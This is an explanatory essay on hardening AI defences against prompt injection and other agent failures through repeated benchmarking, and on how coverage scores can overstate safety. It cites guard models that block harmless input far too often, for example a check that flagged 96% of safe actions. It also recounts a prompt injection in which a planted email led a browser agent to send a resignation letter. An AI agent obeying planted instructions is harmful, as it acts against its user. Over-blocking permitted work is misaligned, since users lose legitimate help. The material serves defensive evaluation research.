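# Improving an AI defence by repeated benchmarking, and the risk of overfitting to the benchmark

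## The measure-and-repair loop and what a rising score is taken to show

An AI system that reads email, answers customers or runs commands on a computer will sometimes receive input written to make it do harm, and it can also do harm by mistake. Developers guard against both with defences. A defence is any component meant to stop harmful inputs or actions, such as a set of rules, a second model that screens what the first one reads, or training that makes the model itself harder to manipulate. Developers measure a defence by running it against a benchmark, a fixed collection of test cases with a fixed scoring method. They look at what the defence missed, repair it and run the same benchmark again. This development loop is ordinary engineering practice, and if the repairs work on the cases that prompted them, the score usually goes up.

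The system may not have become safer by the same amount. Overfitting occurs when a defence improves more on the benchmark than on new cases of the kind the benchmark represents. For example, a developer could copy the harmful test cases into a blocklist and get a perfect score with a defence that stops nothing else. Few developers would do that on purpose, but real repairs fall somewhere between such a list and a proper fix, and the score after the repair can be the same for any of them.

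### Rule filters, guard models and adversarial training

Much recent work on such defences concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI system will read, to make the system act against its user's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration on the company's browser agent, a model that views web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. An email in the user's inbox contained an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, treated the instruction as genuine and sent the resignation letter instead.

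A rule filter tries to stop harmful actions by matching them against written patterns. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes one that sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks each action before it runs. The filter rewrites disguised commands into plain form, compares them with 170 rules and returns one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send to review. Repairing a rule filter means adding or rewording a rule, and anyone can then read what changed.

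A guard model learns to classify text from labelled examples. A well-known one is Llama Guard, a small language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Developers commonly place such a classifier in front of the main model, where it blocks whatever it labels malicious and lets the rest through. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) points out that a wrong block at this stage is final, because the main model never gets to interpret the input. To repair a guard model, developers retrain it on more examples or move the threshold above which it blocks. Either change can also alter how it classifies inputs that nobody had in mind.

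Adversarial training changes the main model. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that work against its browser agent, then trained new versions of the agent against that attacker, prioritizing the attacks that still succeeded. The aim is for the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue the user's task.

### What goes into a benchmark

A system's attack surface is all the attacks that are possible against it, whether or not any test includes them, and for an AI agent it is large. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and sorted the threats by how long they take to play out and by which of seven layers of the system they strike, including the underlying model, the memory, the tools and the other agents it works with. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested threats that build up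 across sessions. Any benchmark covers only the part of the attack surface that its authors selected.

Yang's benchmark has 300 cases in six categories, including file operations, network access and the exposure of passwords and keys. Each case pairs a proposed action with the verdict and risk level the filter should return. The benchmark's rubric consists of its threat categories and scoring rules, and the score depends a good deal on it. On the same 300 cases, Yang's filter returned the expected verdict 95.0% of the time and the expected risk level 73.7%. Coverage is the share of a stated set of threats or test cases that the defence handles correctly. A gap is a threat or test case in the benchmark that the defence fails to handle.

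A benchmark needs harmless cases too, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. Shire and Kim include harmless prompts that are structured like injections, which makes them easy to misjudge. A defence's false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags or blocks. Both rates can be high at once. On the middle of three difficulty levels in *PromptSleuth* (2025), several existing defences flagged every harmless prompt, a false positive rate of 1.00, and still missed between 88% and 99% of the malicious ones.

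Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal against the defended system, so it depends on what counts as the goal. Shire and Kim test the detector alone and count an attack as successful if the detector passes it. *A Real-Time, Self-Tuning Moderator Framework for Adversarial Prompt Detection* (2025) likewise counts the attacks that its filter classifies as harmless. Under that definition, the attack success rate equals the false negative rate. If the test runs the whole system, though, an attack can get past the filter and still fail because the main model ignores it, so the attack success rate may be much lower than the false negative rate.

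A held-out set consists of test cases that played no part in building or repairing the defence. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that its developers train in rounds. After each round they collect its errors on a validation set, work out which kinds of case the training data lacked, and generate more of them. The validation set is therefore not strictly held out, even if none of its cases enter the training data, because the developers use the errors on it to choose what to generate next. For the final test they use outside benchmarks that played no part in these decisions. Yang is similarly careful with a second collection of 630 cases. The filter judged 96.7% of them correctly, but Yang had patched the rules by then and does not present the figure as a held-out result.

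The last distinction is between static tests and adaptive attacks. A static test uses attacks that were written before the defence was built and do not change in response to it. *PIDS-Bench* uses a static setting, where the attacker draws from a fixed mix of six kinds of injection and gets no feedback from the detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the particular defence behaves.

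### One turn of the loop

Suppose a company gives its staff an email assistant, puts a rule filter in front of it and tests the filter on 20 emails. Ten contain a planted instruction and ten are ordinary office mail. On the first run the filter catches six of the emails with planted instructions and lets all ten ordinary ones through. It has handled 16 of the 20 cases correctly, so its coverage of the benchmark is 80%.

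The developer lists the four misses. Three ask the assistant to forward a document to an address outside the company. The fourth is in Portuguese, and all the rules are in English. The developer writes one new rule that flags any email asking for a document to be sent to an outside address, and leaves the Portuguese email for later.

On the second run the filter catches the three forwarding emails and again misses the Portuguese one. It also flags a harmless email, in which the finance office asks for an invoice to go to the external auditors.

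| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful emails caught | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Harmless emails let through | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Coverage of all twenty cases | 80% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 10% |

Coverage rose by ten percentage points because the repair closed three gaps but caused one new false alarm, on the auditors' invoice. If the benchmark had contained only the ten harmful emails, coverage would have risen from 60% to 90% and nobody would have noticed the false alarm.

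False alarms like this one happen in practice, because a repair has to rely on some feature that the missed attacks share, and harmless material may share it too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives figures for several current guard models on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The Granite guard model wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, while two other models in the comparison flagged none, so the problem is avoidable. The effect was far larger in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026), where inserting a single word common in attack data raised refusal rates on harmless input by 40 to 50%. Matched control words did not have that effect.

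Developers can at least detect such damage by testing both cases where a behaviour should occur and cases where it should not. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, gives the example of web search in the company's assistant. Testing only questions that call for a search could have produced a model that searches for almost everything, so the team added questions that the model should answer without searching. The team still needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to find the right balance.

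### Why teams work this way

According to Anthropic, when users tell a team without tests that its agent has got worse after an update, the team can only try things, fix what turns up and hope that nothing else broke. A benchmark lets the team see whether it is making progress. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, reasoning that early changes to a system tend to have effects big enough to show up in a small sample.

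A fixed benchmark also lets a team compare versions of a defence. If the cases and scoring stay the same, a difference between two versions' scores comes from the change to the defence or from chance, since a language model can respond differently to the same input. Anthropic runs each task several times for this reason. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which published draft guidance on the subject in January 2026, observes in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that automated benchmarks are especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, though they cannot meet every aim of an evaluation.

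Once the filter in the example catches the three forwarding emails, the team keeps those emails as regression tests and runs them on every later version to make sure that the repair still holds. Anthropic separates tests of what a system cannot yet do, which should start with a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should stay close to 100%. It moves tasks from the first group to the second once the system passes them reliably. An Anthropic training page describes the same practice for failures in live use. The team that owned each incident writes a test for it, and the test stays in the suite.

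The method extends to loops in which the attacks change each round. *RvB* (2026) set an automated attacking team against an automated defending team for four rounds. The share of attacks that the defence stopped rose from 0% to 45%, and the average number of turns the attackers needed for a breach rose from 1.50 to 11.09. *RvB* also ran what was in effect a regression test, trying later versions of the defence against attacks from earlier rounds, and found that the defence had not lost what it had learned.

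### From a higher score to a safer system

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, much like a psychological test, and argues that a score supports a substantial claim only together with stated assumptions. On this view, what a rise from 80% to 90% is evidence for depends on those assumptions. In the paper's notation, this is M(F) ∧ A → I, where M is the measurements on a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the inference they jointly support. Even a modest inference, from a score to the expected score on new cases from the same source, ordinarily requires three conditions: the test cases must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice, but with wider margins of error.

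Developers and their customers care about a stronger claim, that the repaired system is safer in use. Inferring this from the score requires four premises.

1. The benchmark represents the threats that matter. Its cases have to stand for the attacks that the system will meet in use, and its labels have to be right about which cases are harmful. It also has to stay representative, although security benchmarks go out of date as threats change, as Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, stress.

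2. Repairs last and do no damage elsewhere. A gap that the developer closes in one version has to stay closed in the next, and closing it must not open another gap or block legitimate use. The premise covers damage outside the benchmark as well as damage that the benchmark happens to reveal, like the flagged invoice.

3. Repairs work on unseen cases of the same kind. The usual word for this is transfer. The new rule in the example has to catch other emails that try to get documents out of the company, in other wordings, and not only the three that prompted it.

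4. Attackers will not change in response. The second score describes the repaired filter against the same emails as before. To read it as a forecast, one has to suppose that attackers will go on sending emails like those after the new rule is in place, and will not adapt to it.

Therefore, a higher score means a safer system.

If a premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the score is no longer a good reason to believe it. In such cases, Freiesleben and Zezulka advise narrowing the claim until the evidence supports it. The narrowest version is that the filter now handles 18 of these 20 emails, up from 16. This claim needs none of the four premises.

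## Coverage: what the percentage counts and what it leaves out

The first assumption behind taking a rising score as evidence of a better defence is that the benchmark represents the threats that matter. This depends on which cases it contains and how much each one counts towards the percentage.

### Choosing what to count

Coverage is a weighted share:

C = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here i runs over the cases in the benchmark, cᵢ is 1 if the defence handles case i correctly and 0 if it does not, and wᵢ is the weight of that case. Usually every case has a weight of 1, so coverage is the number of cases handled correctly divided by the total number of cases. Equal weighting is still a choice, because it makes an attack technique with forty cases count forty times as much as a technique with one.

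Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases covering ten techniques, and 82 of the cases use one of the same two techniques. A defence that catches only those 82 cases covers 82% of the cases but 20% of the techniques. The 82% is a fair estimate of the share of attacks the defence would catch if attackers used the techniques in the same proportions as the benchmark. If they picked one of the ten at random, the estimate would be 20%.

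Counting techniques can also make a defence look better than it is. If a benchmark has ten cases of each technique, and a technique counts as covered once the defence catches one of them, a defence that catches one case of each technique covers 100% of the techniques but only 10% of the cases.

Ideally, the weight of each kind of attack in the percentage would reflect how often it occurs and how much harm it does. Developers seldom have these figures for AI agents, so the weights usually depend on how many cases of each kind the benchmark contains.

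Even a single technique or tool may be too coarse a unit, because a checklist that ticks off a tool doesn't show how well defences block each way of using it. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) gives measurements from ordinary company networks by Picus Labs, the research arm of a security vendor. Defences there blocked one well-known password-stealing tool 94% of the time when the simulated attacker used it in its most familiar way, but 17% and 3% of the time for two less familiar uses. The average is 38% if the three uses are weighted equally, but would be about 86% if nine in ten attackers used the familiar way and the rest split evenly between the other two.

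### Four things called coverage

People also use "coverage" to mean different things. They may mean that a rule for the threat exists, that the rule fires when the threat appears, that it produces an alert someone can act on, or that the defence stops the attack.

In the email assistant example, the rule about outside addresses exists once the developer saves it, and it fires if it matches a real email asking for a document. If it then only adds a line to a log with thousands of similar lines, probably nobody will read that line in time. The attack fails only if the assistant does not send the document.

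A filter can contain rules that its benchmarks don't test. Yang's filter includes seven detectors for attacks spread over several steps, where each step looks harmless by itself. Both of Yang's benchmarks present actions one at a time, so the detectors never had a sequence to detect, and Yang found that switching them off changed no accuracy figure on either benchmark. A list of the filter's features would show seven kinds of multi-step attack as covered, but Yang acknowledges that the test results provide no evidence about whether the detectors work.

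An attack success rate also depends on which event the benchmark counts as a success. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark for web agents in which planted instructions diverted the agent in up to 85.7% of attempts, but attackers reached their final goal in only 16.7%. The choice between these two measures could make a defence look about five times better or worse.

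### Why coverage needs a false positive rate

One of the baselines in Yang's paper, NVIDIA's chatbot rule-enforcement toolkit NeMo Guardrails, flagged almost every action. Yang adapted its input check to judge the actions of an agent, with the language model DeepSeek-V3 making each decision. On the 300-case benchmark, this check caught every dangerous action but also flagged 96.2% of the safe ones, including routine programming commands. Yang's simplest baseline, a blocklist of 50 patterns, flagged no safe actions but missed 88.4% of the dangerous ones.

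Overall accuracy hides the difference between these two defences. It also ranks them differently on Yang's two collections of cases.

| | 300 cases | 630 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that call for a block | 43% | 55% |
| NeMo baseline: safe actions flagged | 96.2% | 98.4% |
| NeMo baseline: dangerous actions missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| NeMo baseline: accuracy | 44.7% | 55.1% |
| Blocklist: safe actions flagged | 0.0% | 0.0% |
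| Blocklist: dangerous actions missed | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Blocklist: accuracy | 49.3% | 37.9% |

Each defence's error rates were nearly the same on both collections, but the second collection had a larger share of dangerous cases. The NeMo baseline flags nearly everything, so its accuracy roughly matches that share, and it rose ten points. The blocklist's accuracy fell eleven points because of the same change. Anyone comparing the two by accuracy alone would have chosen the blocklist on the first collection and NeMo on the second.

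NeMo's 96.2% false positive rate probably owes a good deal to how this particular check asked the question. When Yang gave the same DeepSeek-V3 model a short prompt and asked it directly, it flagged 7.5% of the safe actions and missed 2.3% of the dangerous ones, so it could evidently tell most of the cases apart. Yang blames the high rate on NeMo's design, since a needless refusal does little harm in a chatbot, and that may be part of it. The figure should not be taken as a measure of NeMo Guardrails as its users normally run it.

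False positives would be a bigger problem in live use than the benchmark suggests, because nearly all of an agent's actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a day and one of them is dangerous. At a false positive rate of 96.2%, the defence would flag the dangerous action along with about 961 safe ones. Its coverage of harmful actions would be 100%, but its owner would presumably soon switch it off.

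### The MITRE evaluations

Conventional computer security has a much longer record of what happens to coverage figures once companies compete on them. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of how real attackers behave. It distinguishes tactics, the attacker's aims at each stage, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. Since 2018 MITRE has also tested commercial products against the catalogue. In each round, its staff re-enact the methods of one or two known groups of attackers, step by step, on a network where vendors have installed their products. Most are endpoint detection and response systems, which watch an organisation's computers for signs of an attack.

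Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*, set out what MITRE scores. It divides the attack into substeps and puts each product's response to each substep into one of these categories:

- None: the product has no data showing that the event happened.
- Telemetry: the product recorded the event but did not judge it malicious.
- General: the product judged the event malicious, without saying why or how the attacker did it.
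- Tactic: the product also identified the attacker's aim.
- Technique: the product identified both the aim and the method.

MITRE separately records most of the things that people call coverage. A product's visibility is the number of substeps for which it provided at least telemetry, and its analytic coverage is the number for which it provided something better. MITRE also marks detections that came late, or that appeared only after the vendor changed the configuration during the test. In separate protection tests, it records whether the product blocked the attack, and at which step.

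Vendors usually don't explain in their publicity what a percentage counts. MITRE publishes the counts but no scores or rankings, as IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* points out, so someone else calculated every percentage in an advertisement. After an evaluation round based on the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, the vendor CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues found in the data that these steps consisted of 174 substeps. CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the substeps and recorded the other 152, but raised no alarm on 88 of those. Its coverage was thus 100% of steps, 87% of substeps if a record counts as detection, and 37% of substeps if only an alarm counts.

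In the same round, 29 vendors made 7,350 detections, an average of 253 each on 174 substeps. One substep could produce several detections, so dividing the average vendor's detections by the number of substeps would give a coverage of more than 100%. MITRE later changed the rules to record only the most informative detection for each substep.

The disputes continued after that change. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) recounts that Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect result of 2023, although CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100%. CrowdStrike and Microsoft had counted steps that their products logged without raising an alert.

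MITRE also announces in advance which attackers it will imitate, and vendors may tune their products before and during the test. IT-Administrator observes that when a product detects an attack only after being reconfigured mid-test, this mainly shows that the vendor can make it detect an attack the vendor already knows about. In 2024 MITRE increased the harmless background activity to make the test realistic. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings that turned all kinds of noise into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real security team.

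Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, objected to the 100% claims after that round. She said a vendor that makes one is probably showing only its favourable results, using settings unrealistic for a real environment, or treating a chance to learn as a competition, and may be doing several of these at once. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) repeated her warning a year later, when several vendors were again advertising 100% in particular categories. The substep counts from the Carbanak and FIN7 round support her point about selective reporting, and the noisy settings of 2024 support her point about configuration.

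Techzine puts the average detection score at 75% in 2022 and 73% in 2023. In 2024 two thirds of the participants detected less than half, and in 2025 the average was close to 100%. MITRE imitates different attackers each year, and the participants had also changed, so the rise doesn't show that the products suddenly improved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, as saying that the rounds should not serve as a benchmark over time. Techzine attributes the rise to weaker participants leaving, but Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, which had both claimed 100% in 2023, had left too.

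Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an account of the 2025 round, shows what the near-perfect average left out. CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET produced a handful of alerts for each scenario, with related events grouped together, while Sophos and Trend Micro produced hundreds (some of which their consoles may have hidden as low priority). One protection test consisted entirely of harmless activity, and Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of it. Sophos had also reported 100% detection. The percentage depends on labelling activity as legitimate or malicious, and MITRE dropped another test because it was too hard to tell an administrator's legitimate changes from an attacker's.

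By then many vendors had stopped taking part. The number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew from the 2025 round in June, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to put their resources into product development. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, was more critical. He called the tests "vendor theater" in which companies spent heavily on publicity with little gain in security, although his own company took part that year.

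MITRE accepted some of the criticism. Clancy told Infosecurity Magazine that taking part demands a lot of staff time and that his team tries to make the test harder every year, adding that "sometimes, we don't get the balance quite right". A forum where vendors had helped set each round's aims had also lapsed, and he promised to revive it for 2026. When it released the 2025 results, MITRE (2025) said it had shifted the emphasis towards blocking attacks and producing fewer, more useful alerts. Both changes make it harder to get a good result by alerting on everything.

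A 2026 round of the MITRE evaluations is under way. Field Effect (2026), a Canadian security company, announced in May that it was taking part without adjusting its product to the scenario. It also advertised detections across 100% of attack steps in 2024. In September, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reported that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos were among the vendors joining a programme run by the British tester SE Labs, as the MITRE evaluations faced changes. Vendors that join the SE Labs programme can also stay in the MITRE evaluations.

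Other testers limit what vendors can claim in their own ways. AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian laboratory, scores immediate alerts separately from activity that the product only recorded at each of 14 stages of an attack. It also runs scenarios of harmless administrative work. But it names only the products that pass, so a buyer cannot tell from its list of nine certified products how many failed.

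### Measuring what a benchmark omits

The MITRE percentages, whatever their faults, refer to a published list of substeps. But nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI agent can do harm, so we cannot directly calculate what share of them a benchmark contains. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) look for omissions indirectly. In effect, they close every gap in an existing benchmark, then generate new cases and count how many still go wrong.

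They applied the method to four environments from each of three safety benchmarks for agents that use tools. An environment is a simulated setting, such as an email account or a travel service, together with the tools the agent can use there. The procedure for each environment has four steps.

1. A language model reads each case in the benchmark and writes a rule that would have prevented the failure, in the form "MUST" or "MUST NOT".
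2. An algorithm repeatedly picks the rule that makes the most remaining benchmark cases safe, until none is left. A person then removes duplicates. This leaves between 7 and 20 rules, which together stand for everything the benchmark can teach.
3. Another language model lists sequences of tool use in which something could plausibly go wrong, and turns them into 500 new test cases.
4. The agent attempts the new cases with the rules added to its instructions, one rule after another. After each rule, the cases that a judge model now considers safe drop out. The cases still unsafe at the end, divided by all 500, give the uncovered rate.

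In one of the examples that guide the generator, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly accounts to the head of billing. The address book has two matching entries, one of them an outside contractor. The agent picks the first and sends confidential accounts out of the company, even though nobody has attacked it. Most of the new cases involve ordinary or ambiguous requests, so the audit covers accidents as much as attacks.

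Chen and colleagues count a case as new only if the rules drawn from the old cases fail to make it safe. This has an advantage over comparing descriptions of cases, because how similar two cases look doesn't reliably show whether they need the same remedy.

| Model running the agent | Environments | Lowest uncovered rate | Highest uncovered rate | Email environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 12.8% | 78.0% | 56.4% |
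| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12 | 5.6% | 63.2% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 10.2% | 34.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 27.8% | 46.4% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 6.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% |

The paper's summary is that existing benchmarks leave more than 20% of unsafe behaviour uncovered. This holds for many of the combinations but not for GPT-5, which stayed below 20% in all five environments where it ran. A single figure is misleading because the uncovered rate depends on the agent as well as the benchmark. In the email column, every row has the same environment and source benchmark, yet the rate varies from about 10% to 56%. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 is better at applying a rule to situations the rule does not cover, in which case it would learn more from the same benchmark. Llama's figures may be low because it often fails at tasks in general. Even without the extra rules, it completed only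 56% to 72% of simple harmless tasks, so it may also have failed at harmful ones.

The percentages do not estimate the share of real incidents that a benchmark would miss, because the researchers told the generator to discard any failure that a simple rule would easily prevent. The percentages also depend on the generator. When the researchers simply asked a model for unsafe cases in the email environment, the uncovered rate for GPT-4o-mini was 31.8% instead of 56.4%. For any generator, the rate rose at first with the number of cases, then levelled off at a level that depended on the environment.

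The figures also depend on which model is the judge. Replacing the main judge with one based on GPT-4.1 lowered the email figure from 56.4% to 45.8% and raised the figure for a banking environment from 37.8% to 43.6%. The main judge is 91.5% accurate, and an error rate of 8.5% makes it hard to tell how much of an uncovered rate of 6.6% is real.

Chen and colleagues checked for the fault that made the NeMo baseline fail. They gave the agents harmless tasks with and without the rules, and the rules lowered the success rate by an average of five percentage points. Each environment had only 25 tasks, so one extra failure lowers its success rate by four points, and the check can rule out wholesale refusal but not much else.

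Despite these caveats, the results show that failures exist outside the benchmark, and I would not call that a small finding. For every agent and in every environment, a developer could have fixed every failure in the benchmark and still been left with new ones that a language model was able to find.

### Components that benchmarks leave untested

The audit covers only the environments and tools already in a benchmark, so it cannot reveal that the benchmark leaves out a whole part of the system. Finding such a gap requires comparing benchmarks with how agents are built. Shahriar and colleagues counted the channels through which harmful material can reach an agent, then checked 25 benchmark papers to see which of these channels they had tested.

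| Channel | Benchmark papers that test it, of 25 |
|---|---|
| Responses from tools | 14 |
| The user's own request | 9 |
| Memory that persists between tasks | 1 |
| Messages from other agents | 0 |
| The agent's review of its own output | 0 |

Part of the reason is that testing the user's request takes only a prompt, while testing memory requires an agent that remembers. AgentDojo, one of the few agent security benchmarks used in several papers, clears the context between tasks, so it cannot detect attacks that plant something in memory for later. Many benchmarks also simulate their tools, which can hide failures. One benchmark that ran real tools exposed 32 kinds of failure, compared with 16 in simulation.

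Using several benchmarks together would help if they covered different channels, but the count suggests they mostly cover the same two. Their results are also difficult to compare, because 93 of the 124 benchmarks and datasets the survey found in its papers on threats appeared in only one paper.

No paper in the survey attacked an agent through its review of its own output, so there is no evidence on whether this untested channel is dangerous. Five papers did attack messages between agents, and in one of these an attacker who intercepted and rewrote the messages succeeded more than 70% of the time in most configurations. The coverage formula gives all attacks on these messages a weight of zero. A defence that never checks messages from other agents would lose no points for it on any of the 25 benchmarks.

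## Why closing gaps raises coverage, and when the gain lasts

A rising score is weak evidence of a safer system if repairs wear off or open new gaps elsewhere, even if the benchmark represents every threat that matters. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) sets out conditions under which repeated testing and repair is certain to succeed. (The Stackelberg model is a separate part of the paper, about how much a defender should spend when attackers respond.) The conditions are demanding, and there is now some evidence on whether real defences meet them.

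### A model of testing and repair

In the model, X is the attack surface, Dₜ is the set of attacks that the defence covers at the start of round t, and Vₜ is the rest of X, the attacks that still work. In each round the developer tests the system, discovers some of the attacks in Vₜ and repairs the defence. The same attack on a language model can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next, so "covers" may have to mean that an attack's chance of success is below a chosen limit. A single retest is then weak evidence that a repair worked, because an attack that succeeds one time in ten will fail a single retest 90% of the time even if nobody has repaired anything.

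The main theorem takes X to be a fixed set of N attacks and makes three assumptions.

1. Discovery: in every round, testing has at least probability ε of finding each attack that still works, whatever happened in earlier rounds.
2. Repair: if testing finds an attack, the defence covers it by the next round.
3. Retention: once the defence covers an attack, it goes on covering it.

Let T be the first round in which no working attack is left. Then, for any number of rounds t,

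P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The proof follows one attack at a time.

1. Take an attack that works at the start. Testing misses it in the first round with probability at most 1 − ε. If testing finds it, the repair closes it.
2. A closed attack stays closed, so this one can still work after t rounds only if testing missed it t times in a row. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The rounds need not be independent, because the discovery assumption sets a minimum chance whatever happened before.
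3. The probability that at least one of the N attacks still works is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities, which is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ.

This bound shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, so the defence is certain to cover all of X eventually. How long it takes depends mostly on ε. Majumdar and Chavan simplify the bound to t ≥ ln(N/δ)/ε, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. To be 95% sure of covering 300 attacks (δ = 0.05), a developer needs 174 rounds if testing has a 5% chance of finding each attack in each round, or 44 if the chance is 20%. (The original bound is slightly tighter and gives 170 and 39.) The number of attacks matters much less. Halving it to 150 only reduces the 174 rounds to 161.

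### Full coverage of a fixed benchmark

If the defence responds the same way each time, a developer who runs every case of a fixed benchmark in every round will find every gap among those cases. So ε = 1 for the benchmark, and the bound falls to zero after one round. If the repairs work and last, the defence then covers the whole benchmark.

Majumdar and Chavan show that the theorem still holds when repairs succeed only some of the time, as long as a failed repair does no harm. ε is then smaller, because it is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that the repair works. On a 300-case benchmark where half of all repairs fail, 13 rounds would still give a 95% chance of full coverage. Repeated repair is enough to bring a fixed benchmark to 100%, so reaching 100% is little evidence of how the defence performs outside the benchmark.

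Outside the benchmark, the discovery assumption may fail. The theorem needs one value of ε that holds for every attack in X. If X includes an attack that testing can never find, that value is 0, the bound becomes N, and the theorem guarantees nothing for X as a whole. For example, none of the 20 emails in the email assistant's benchmark has a planted instruction inside an attachment, so the developer could run them 174 times and learn nothing about attacks of that kind.

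This happened to the guard model described in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), which retrains when a detector marks incoming prompts as unlike those it already knows. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, tested it on six new threats, two of which were kinds of misinformation that read like ordinary text. The detector never flagged either kind, so the guard never retrained on them. Its F1 scores on the two were 18.80 and 70.05. F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and falls when a guard misses harmful material or flags harmless material. A competing guard model from the security company Sangfor scored about 99 on both after retraining. The comparison is not neutral, because some of the paper's authors work for Sangfor, but the reason for AdaptiveGuard's failure is clear enough.

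Sangfor learns about harmful content of this kind mostly from customers who notice that the guard has let it through. Reports from live use can cover attacks that no test contains. But as Majumdar and Chavan point out, such a report comes after the failure, so it can only help prevent later failures.

Testing for a threat now and then may not be enough either. Their paper also covers the case where the chance of discovery declines over time, and the outcome then depends on how fast it declines. If the chance of finding an attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, testing is certain to find it eventually. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% chance that testing never finds it.

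### An attack surface that grows

An AI system's attack surface rarely stays fixed for long. New attacks become possible when a model can read longer documents or gets access to a new tool. Majumdar and Chavan therefore prove a second theorem for the case where X, the set of possible attacks, grows without limit and each attack has its own minimum chance of discovery from the moment it becomes possible. If repairs work and last, the defence eventually covers each attack, but there may never be a moment when it covers all of them.

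A simple illustration is an endless list of attacks x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, where the defence covers the first n attacks after n rounds. Every attack is eventually covered, but after any round the next one on the list is still uncovered.

The number of open attacks can be large. Suppose ten new attacks become possible each round, and testing has a 5% chance per round of finding each open attack. An attack then stays open for 20 rounds on average, so after a while about 200 attacks are open at any time, even though the developer eventually closes every one. A benchmark written in the first round would meanwhile show full coverage.

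### Repairing a case and repairing its cause

The calculations so far assume that each repair blocks only the attack that prompted it, but many repairs block other attacks too. The developer of the email filter could have blocked the exact text of the three forwarding emails, but instead wrote a rule against any request to send a document to an outside address. The developer could also have stopped the assistant from sending documents outside the company without the user's approval, which would work however the email was worded. Each of these three repairs would close the same three gaps in the benchmark.

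Majumdar and Chavan use the term "patch region" for a group of attacks that one repair can close, and they calculate how much time such repairs save. Suppose 300 attacks fall into ten regions of 30, and the developer tests one attack at random in each round. If each repair closes only one attack, closing all 300 takes 300 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/300) rounds on average, or about 1,885. Near the end, almost every test hits an attack that the developer has already closed. If each repair closes a whole region, the average is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds.

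The saving depends on the repair blocking every attack in the region, including those nobody has tried. A fixed benchmark cannot confirm this, because it contains only attacks the developer has already seen.

### Whether later versions keep earlier repairs

Developers often keep past failures as regression tests, but Majumdar and Chavan note that a defence can start failing one of these tests again while the test is still stored in a database.

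Some backsliding is likely. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) cites research in which further training quickly eroded many of a model's safeguards, even when the trainers meant no harm. It adds that the common methods of preventing such forgetting offer no formal guarantee. A defence can also get worse without being changed itself, so *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of past failures whenever the underlying model, the prompts or the document collection changes.

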